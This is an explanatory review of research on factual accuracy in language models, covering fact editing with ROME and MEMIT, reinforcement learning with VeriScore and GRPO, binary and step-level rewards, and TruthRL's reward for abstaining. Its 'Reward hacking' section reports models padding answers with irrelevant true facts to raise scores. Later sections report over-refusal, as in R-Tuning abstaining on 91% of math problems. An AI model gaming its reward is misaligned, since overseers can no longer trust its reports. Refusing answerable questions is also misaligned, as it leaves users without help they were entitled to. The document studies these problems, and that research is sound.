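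In a test that inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

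Meng and colleagues note that ROME changes one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's iconic landmark. They also note that an edited model makes up facts to go with the new one. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

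### Thousands of edits with MEMIT

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to many facts at once. The new version, MEMIT, calculates one combined update for all the facts and spreads it over several layers, so each layer changes only a little. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses six layers. The first makes a sixth of the required change, the second makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last completes it.

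After 10,000 true facts were added in one batch, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of questions about them and to 89.7% of reworded versions. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row instead, the model's accuracy was 21.0% on the new facts and 0.9% on unrelated ones.

### Realistic tests of editing

Such high scores depend partly on how researchers measure success. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing for its most natural purpose, correcting a model's wrong answers. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat one fact at a time, starting from the original model each time. The six methods they tested corrected 38.5% of the errors on average, while earlier evaluations had reported about 96%.

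Two features of the older tests explain most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer. If an edited model is asked to name the photographer Grete Stern's husband, Horacio Coppola, and starts with the wrong first name, the test still inserts "Horacio" before checking whether "Coppola" comes next. The second is that the tests cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever follows. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. When Llama-3-8b had to end its answers without this cutoff, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%.

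Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another, as a company might when correcting errors over time. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b-chat in percent. The last column shows how well the model kept unrelated facts.

| Method | Corrected, single edits | Corrected, after 1,000 edits | Unrelated facts kept, after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (limited fine-tuning) | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
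| ROME | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MEND (a network that predicts the weight change) | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE (an added memory) | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| GRACE (an added memory) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |

No method both corrected the errors and preserved the rest of the model's knowledge. The average for single edits is low in large part because of GRACE and WISE, since ROME, MEMIT and limited fine-tuning each corrected more than half of the errors. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but even then every method corrected fewer than 30% of the errors in Llama-3-8b.

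Results from other tests differ on how soon the damage begins. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical facts in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and found that accuracy on trivia and school math fell to about zero after 50 edits with either ROME or MEMIT. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME had collapsed by 25 edits on GPT-2 XL. It also collapsed on GPT-J, where MEMIT kept a perfect score throughout the recorded edits. An older study of up to 2,000 consecutive edits, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), found that MEMIT steadily affected related facts in GPT-J, but that ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits. MEMIT therefore seems more durable than ROME on GPT-J, but its good results do not carry over reliably to newer models.

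*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that an edit survived less well if a later one concerned the same subject. ROME's formula may explain this. Two facts about the Space Needle have nearly the same key, so the second update changes the value that the first one stored.

AlphaEdit, a newer method, restricts MEMIT's weight changes to directions that should preserve existing facts. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that it can handle up to 3,000 sequential edits. That may be enough for a short list of corrections, but not for keeping a model up to date with the news. Yang and colleagues did not test methods that put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights, but they acknowledge that these may answer questions better.

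## Meta's online training for long factual answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. They usually learn to do this through reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, where a program can check the result. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models with related models that answer directly. VeriScore was used to check long answers to six sets of prompts, and both reasoning models were less accurate.

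| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer to its counterpart's. GPT-4o chose QwQ's answers 68% of the time even though most of the claims in them were unsupported, so a high win rate doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate.

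Researchers, most of them at Meta, suspected that training on math and code had neglected facts, so they trained a small reasoning model with a reward for factual accuracy. They published the method in August 2025 and a revised version in July 2026.

### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Other tests give conflicting results, even for the same two DeepSeek models. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that R1 did better than V3 on short factual questions. Li and Ng (2025) found in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that R1 did worse than V3 on tests built around misconceptions and plausible wrong answers.

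| Test | V3 | R1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, factual precision | 55.0 | 44.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 28.5 | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | 76.8 | 79.0 | Yao and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 53.0 | 45.2 | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval, choosing the true answer of two | 70.6 | 51.8 | Li and Ng |

Yao and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their training. Four models trained with both supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning improved on both of the study's tests. Models given only one of these stages mostly got worse. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. But R1 went through both stages and was still less accurate in long answers, so which stages a model went through can't be the whole explanation.

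Li and Ng report that a small model trained on R1's outputs chose the true answer in HaluEval only 11.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The model may have failed to answer in the expected format, so some of the lowest scores may not reflect a lack of knowledge. In the same tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o, which answers directly.

In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment by switching reasoning on and off in one model, Qwen3-8B, and testing it on TriviaQA. Reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of the questions and turned right answers wrong on 7.5%, which raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. Reasoning also raised overall accuracy in the four other sizes of Qwen3 they tested, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

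The effect of extended reasoning depends on the task. In *HalluWorld* (2026), it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions the model could answer by reading the context carefully. The error rate rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next, which require working through a chain of events. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models about things that do not exist, but allowing a model to reason more did not raise the rate.

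Switching reasoning on and off also leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot show what the training did. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which one specific change made a model better at reasoning but less factual. Developers usually change the data, the rewards and the optimization method together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Chen and colleagues' result therefore holds only for two pairs of models on long answers, and it is still unknown whether learning to reason itself causes hallucination.

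### The three parts of the reward

Online training keeps scoring new answers, so its reward has to be quick to compute. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer $y$ and support for $F$ of them, Chen and colleagues set the reward at

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ beats } y_{\text{ref}}]$$

An answer that doesn't follow the required format, with the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections, gets −1 instead.

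The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, so the number of correct claims is divided by the total number of claims plus 1. Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims and puts very short answers at a slight disadvantage. An answer with one claim scores 0.50 if that claim is correct, while an answer with thirty claims, all correct, scores 0.97.

The second term rewards detail. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before.

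The third term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer over $y_{\text{ref}}$, an answer from the original model. The judge is also the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes its own answer and then compares the two.

The table applies the formula to three invented answers, using natural logarithms. The third answer is an accurate encyclopedia article on the wrong subject. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers every question with the same article, which would be useless but would score very well on both precision and detail.

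| Answer | $T$ | $F$ | Beats original? | First term only | $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0$ | $\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 3 | 3 | No | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.750 |
| Detailed | 40 | 30 | Yes | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.832 |
| Off-topic article | 40 | 40 | No | 0.976 | 1.013 | 0.976 |

The first term alone slightly favors the terse answer, but adding either of the other terms puts the detailed one ahead. The off-topic article still scores highest in every column, because a relevance bonus of 0.1 can't make up for ten unsupported claims out of forty. So the formula doesn't rule out this kind of cheating, though a separate penalty for moving too far from the starting model makes such an extreme case less likely.

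### Checking an answer in five seconds

The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes per answer because it processes sentences and claims mostly one at a time. Chen and colleagues rewrote it to extract claims from all the sentences at once, send the web searches without waiting for each to finish, and then check all the claims in parallel. Several copies of Llama-3.3-70B, running on 32 graphics processors, did the extraction and checking. This cut the average time to under five seconds.

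Training used about 16,000 answers, four for each of about 4,000 prompts. Checking them one at a time would take 22 days at two minutes per answer, but only 22 hours at five seconds per answer.

### How GRPO uses the scores

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek developed for math. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically as large as the model, to predict what reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model write a group of $N$ answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

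$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

$A_i$ is called the advantage of answer $i$. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.83, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.56. The average is 0.70, so the advantages are 0.13, 0.05, −0.04 and −0.14. The algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t^i)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction that raises its logarithm fastest. Every token in the first two answers becomes more likely, and every token in the last two becomes less likely. The model then answers the next prompts with its new weights. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the scores teach the model nothing.

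The full algorithm also limits how far a token's probability can move when several updates use the same answers. Chen and colleagues made only one update per group, so that limit had no effect. They also did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as the original GRPO does. Dividing would make a group of answers with nearly equal rewards count as much as a group with clear differences.

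### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues had Llama 4 write about 7,000 questions that people might ask, such as how anti-reflective coatings work, to use as training prompts. They used 3,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning. The original model wrote ten answers, with reasoning, to each prompt, and they trained it on the answer with the highest precision. They used the remaining 4,000 prompts for either GRPO or DPO. For DPO, they formed 3,700 preference pairs whose answers differed clearly in precision but were nearly equal in length, so that the model would not just learn to write less.

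The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate compares each model with the original, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

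GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. DPO reached almost the same precision, so the advantage of online training is in the other two columns. The comparison is not quite even because the GRPO reward included a judgment of overall quality, while the DPO pairs reflected only precision and length.

On prompts chosen to be hard for leading models, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, but the win rate was only 47.1%. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported.

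In one example, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a false founder, gave an exact number of emergency visits per year, and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left these out and correctly gave the hospital's origin as an almshouse in 1736. Its reasoning included a claim that it had verified the address before, although it had no search tool.

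The trained model also credited Bellevue with a role in developing insulin coma therapy for schizophrenia, but the psychiatrist Manfred Sakel developed it in Berlin and Vienna, and Bellevue adopted it later. Chen and colleagues praise the training for bringing out the Bellevue detail, which they describe as the first use of the therapy.

No one systematically checked the trained model's answers by hand. Chen and colleagues cite the cost, about $4 per answer, though at that price checking 250 answers would cost only $1,000. They acknowledge that the model may have learned the quirks of VeriScore. As a partial safeguard, they evaluated it with the original VeriScore software, which uses different models to extract and check claims. They trained only an 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how much a larger one would gain.

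### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Chen and colleagues saw it in early experiments when they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both precision and detail, although it said little about Wildes.

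They then trained the model with different parts of the reward switched on.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
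| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail looked best on VeriScore alone, with the highest precision (74.5%) and far more supported claims than the original model. But it had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question.

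Adding the relevance judge restored the win rate and lowered precision by less than two points. The main results come from this version, which sets $\lambda = 0$ and so removes the detail term from the published formula. The number of supported claims still rose, perhaps because of the 1 added to $T$ and because judges tend to rate detailed answers higher.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward relevant detail in another way. Before training, they have the original model answer each question eight times, check its claims against Wikipedia, and turn the supported ones into a checklist. The reward includes the share of the checklist that an answer covers, so a long digression adds little to the reward. A small model trained on the checked claims scores the truth of everything else, so training needs no web searches. They report a better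 balance of precision and recall than with rewards based on FActScore. Because the checklist contains only facts that the original model could already state, it encourages the model to use what it knows and not to attempt claims beyond that.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replace the score with a yes-or-no judgment. A program retrieves passages related to the answer, and another model reads them with the whole answer. The reward is 1 if that model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Because this method does not split the answer into claims, it can check two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

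The binary reward removes the incentive to pad answers. Adding ten true but irrelevant facts to an answer with one error raises its VeriScore, but its binary reward is still 0.

However, the binary reward strongly encourages short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of earning the reward, and one with thirty has a 21% chance. The main protection against overly short answers is the penalty for moving away from the original model. When that penalty was weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty prevented this.

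Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several methods. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of incorrect claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval uses another model to judge general helpfulness, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
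| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Online, general quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced hallucination most and left helpfulness almost unchanged. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims the model dropped were wrong. Much of the improvement on short questions came from the model answering "I don't know". Rewarding only general quality made long answers slightly less accurate.

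The VeriScore reward in this comparison had no relevance term, so the comparison does not test Meta's full method. Chen and colleagues also found that their win rate dropped without that term. Either the relevance judge or the binary reward may therefore prevent this loss, but neither paper compares the two directly. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which partly explains the good scores on those tests.

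Helpfulness still fell when the researchers used a binary reward alone, giving 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5. It also fell when the checker rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, because the model learned to write in the style the checker scored highly.

The reward checks only whether the retrieved passages contradict a claim, so a model could earn it by making unsupported false claims too obscure for the passages to mention. The final evaluation did require support for each claim, and the model improved there too, which suggests that it did not rely much on such claims.

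### Rewards for single reasoning steps

All these rewards score an answer as a whole, and GRPO then gives every token the same advantage. Like ordinary DPO, GRPO can therefore reinforce errors, such as false sentences in a chain of thought that still leads to a good answer.

Unfaithful sentences are common in the chains of thought of small models. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 questions about news articles. Its final answer was faithful to the article 67.4% of the time, but 94% of its chains of thought contained at least one unfaithful sentence.

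Li and Ng had already proposed a method, FSPO, that scores each sentence of the reasoning: +1 if a supplied passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to a reward for the right final answer, then corrects the advantage sentence by sentence. If an answer has an advantage of −0.5, a supported sentence in its reasoning gets +0.5 instead, while a contradicted one keeps −0.5. The model can therefore learn even from a group in which every final answer is wrong.

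Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 math problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%, and accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems from 65.2% to 89.5%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found much smaller benefits in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They applied FSPO to Qwen3-4B-Base, which also started at 48.0% on HaluEval. FSPO raised the score to 54.3%, compared with 51.1% for ordinary GRPO, but did slightly worse than GRPO on TruthfulQA. The models differ, but the results suggest that much of the original improvement may not carry over.

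Nie and colleagues add a way to repair faulty reasoning during training. When a checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the model writes a new continuation from just before it. Training then compares the two versions, which are identical up to that point. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average results on five sets of questions about supplied texts, so the results measure faithfulness, not factuality.

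| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL (Nie and colleagues' method) | 79.8% | 62.3 |

GRPO made the answers more faithful but less often correct, while FaithRL improved both.

Checking each step against a text requires having the right text. Hu, Hu and colleagues avoid this need by checking whether each step agrees with the model's other attempts at the same problem. This seemed promising because, in an analysis of Qwen3-4B's reasoning errors, nearly 70% of the hallucinations concerned something the model got right when asked about it separately. Their method reduced the share of all problems with such an error from 22.8% to 16.9%. Its average score on math and hallucination tests was only 1 to 2 points above that of the best competing method, and training took about 40% longer. Like FactTune-MC,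 it cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently.

Wang and colleagues address cases where reasoning leads a model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have got the question right. They put answers written with and without reasoning in the same GRPO group, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time with reasoning and 80% without. The average rewards are then −0.2 and 0.6, so an evenly mixed group averages 0.2. In a group where every answer uses reasoning, a right answer has an advantage of 1.2 and a wrong one −0.8. In the mixed group, the advantages of answers with reasoning fall to 0.8 and −1.2. Training therefore discourages reasoning on questions where it lowers accuracy and encourages it where it helps. Wang and colleagues report more accurate answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on several factual tests, with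 no loss of mathematical ability.

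## TruthRL and the reward for admitting ignorance

A reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. This gives a model no incentive to abstain, because a guess is sometimes right. Kalai and colleagues find the same flaw in the tests that developers use to compare models, and argue that it helps explain why models still hallucinate after post-training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward so that abstaining scores better than a wrong answer. The team developed the method mostly at Meta and first posted it in September 2025.

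### The case against right-or-wrong grading

The argument of Kalai and colleagues has three premises:

1. Most influential tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
2. Under such grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.
3. Developers train and select models to do well on these tests.

If all three premises hold, developers end up with models that guess. For the first, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine of them give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate each answer from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

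When a benchmark gives points for correct answers and no penalty for wrong ones, guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Suppose a model doesn't know the birthdays of 3,650 people. If it guesses every time, it earns about 10 points and states about 3,640 false birthdays, yet it ranks above a model that abstains every time and earns nothing.

This is why Kalai and colleagues expect little from new hallucination tests. A model that abstains when it should would do well on those tests but score worse on all the others. They would rather change the scoring of the existing tests.

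### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

points from answering. This is above zero when $p/(1-p) > c$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the tester therefore sets

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for $t = 0.75$ and 9 points for $t = 0.9$. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that assigns 80% probability to Yo-Yo Ma having been born in Paris should answer when the penalty is 3, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. When the penalty is 9, its expected score is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it should abstain.

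Exams have long used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state $t$. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious to make their models, and no single model is best for every penalty. When the question states $t$, the best policy is always to answer whenever confidence exceeds $t$. Testers can check whether a model follows this policy by asking it the same questions with different values of $t$.

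### Objections to the argument

The third premise has the least evidence. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximizes a test score, but they do not measure how much test scores shape training. A developer can report accuracy on a test but train the model with a different reward.

A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A model with 95% confidence in a misconception will state it even when a wrong answer loses 9 points. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less closely afterward.

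A single penalty also treats all errors alike, so a birthday that is off by a day is penalized as much as a dangerous drug dose. Kalai and colleagues accept this problem and say the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that the harm depends on the user and the task. They also accept that a model has options besides answering or abstaining, such as hedging, leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant.

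Search doesn't remove the incentive either. When a search turns up nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

Despite its title, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) leaves open whether a scoring rule could solve the problem. Like the later theorem about pretraining, it doesn't rule out a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer, though such a model no longer matches the distribution of its training text.

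### TruthRL's three-way reward

Wei and colleagues gave a model short factual questions and had another model check its answers against the correct ones. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

TruthRL uses GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. For example, if a model answers the question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace four times, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of the four.

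| Answer | Two-way reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| I don't know | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Beijing | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Boston | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

The average reward is −0.5 in the two-way scheme and −0.25 in the three-way one. Training with two-way rewards therefore makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does "Beijing". With three-way rewards, "I don't know" becomes somewhat more likely, though training favors "Paris" more strongly. TruthRL also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the last column to about 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90 but leaves the signs the same.

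The difference is greater when the model never finds the right answer. In a group with one abstention and three wrong cities, the two-way reward gives all four responses −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, the abstention has an advantage of 0.75.

A model that is right with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from answering. This exceeds the 0 for abstaining only when $p$ is above 50%, so TruthRL's penalty for wrong answers matches Kalai and colleagues' penalty for $t = 0.5$. GRPO applies this threshold without measuring the model's confidence. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average reward is negative, which happens when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

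### Results on four tests

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a benchmark for models that use retrieved documents. They tested the models on CRAG and on three question sets the models had not trained on: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, which requires combining facts; and MuSiQue, which requires longer chains of facts. The table shows Llama's results as percentages of questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

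| Test | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | No | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 15.4 → 45.0 |
| Natural Questions | No | 43.9 → 43.8 | 49.2 → 30.9 | 6.9 → 25.3 |
| HotpotQA | No | 34.0 → 33.2 | 53.9 → 18.9 | 12.1 → 47.9 |
| MuSiQue | No | 10.5 → 8.2 | 64.7 → 16.0 | 24.8 → 75.8 |
| CRAG | Yes | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 44.9 → 53.7 | 50.7 → 24.9 | 4.4 → 21.4 |
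| HotpotQA | Yes | 44.6 → 52.3 | 49.0 → 14.9 | 6.4 → 32.8 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 12.5 → 15.0 | 73.0 → 15.9 | 14.5 → 69.1 |

Without documents, the number of right answers barely changed, and abstentions replaced most of the errors. With documents, the model also gave more right answers, so it had learned to use the documents better as well as when to abstain. On CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, most of the gain came from right answers, which rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose from 10.7% to 14.6%.

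Wei and colleagues rank methods by truthfulness, which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. On CRAG with documents, Llama's score rose from 5.3 to 37.2. On MuSiQue, its score was still −7.7 without documents and −0.9 with them, below the 0 that a program would get by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Training online helped TruthRL reduce errors. When Llama was given documents, DPO lowered its average error rate only from 54.1% to 51.1%, while TruthRL lowered it to 18.8%. Repeating DPO with fresh answers brought the rate down to 31.7% after three rounds, but it rose again in the fourth.

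The improvement was smaller for a larger model. TruthRL reduced the average error rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its share of correct answers stayed at about 51%. GPT-5, without this training, got 65% right and 28% wrong.

### How abstention changed during training

With the two-way reward, abstention quickly fell to almost nothing, but with the three-way reward, the model kept abstaining on a substantial share of questions. The first result supports part of Kalai and colleagues' third premise, because it shows that right-or-wrong scoring removes abstention when developers train on it.

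Wei and colleagues found that the share of abstentions rose throughout training in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, but fell in groups with at least one right answer. The reward doesn't guarantee this fall, since abstention has a positive advantage in the Yo-Yo Ma group even though that group has a right answer. But "Paris" has a larger advantage there, and as right answers become more common, the group's average reward rises above zero and abstention gets a negative advantage.

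The trained model also abstained on the right questions. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained on 84.5% and got 15.5% wrong. The model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Three-way training reduced right answers as well as errors. With documents, Llama got an average of 52.2% of questions right after two-way training and 44.4% after three-way training, while its errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. If the models otherwise behaved alike, about one in five of the additional abstentions replaced a right answer. Many users would accept this trade-off, but not someone who can easily check an answer and would rather have a guess to start from.

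Qwen paid more. Without documents, its share of right answers fell from 22.7% before training to 18.6%, a loss of almost a fifth.

R-Tuning, an older approach, is far more prone to over-refusal. It samples many answers to each training question and fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" when none is right. Wei and colleagues tried it with 256 samples per question. The model then abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's school math problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning. After TruthRL, the model solved 84.6%. R-Tuning's fixed list of unknown questions seems to have taught the model to abstain on any question in an unfamiliar form, whereas TruthRL's groups of sampled answers reflect what the model can do at each point in training.

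Raising the reward for abstaining raises the threshold for answering. If abstaining earns $r$, answering is worthwhile when $2p - 1 > r$, or $p > (1+r)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $r$ on CRAG with documents provided.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
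| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. The model would therefore have answered about 63% of the newly refused questions correctly, as one would expect if its confidence on them was between 50% and 75%.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their measure also scores abstention as 0, which favors that reward. If the measure gave half a point for abstaining, a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how much worse an error is than no answer.

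A poor checker can also cause over-refusal. When a simple rule-based program, rather than a language model, judged the answers, Llama learned to abstain on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A likely reason is that the program rejected right answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a checker accepts only half of all right answers, a model that is right 90% of the time is marked right only 45% of the time, so abstaining becomes its best policy.

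### Rubric rewards for long answers

In a long answer, a model can refuse implicitly by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 if every sentence in its answer was supported by a supplied document or general knowledge, and 0 otherwise. The answers became more reliable but less complete.

To counter this, they gave each training question a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Two commercial models wrote the points and marked each as required or optional. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points, its coverage is

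$$C = 0.8\,\frac{r_c}{r_t}$$

and once it covers them all, optional points can add up to 0.2. The full reward is

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$$

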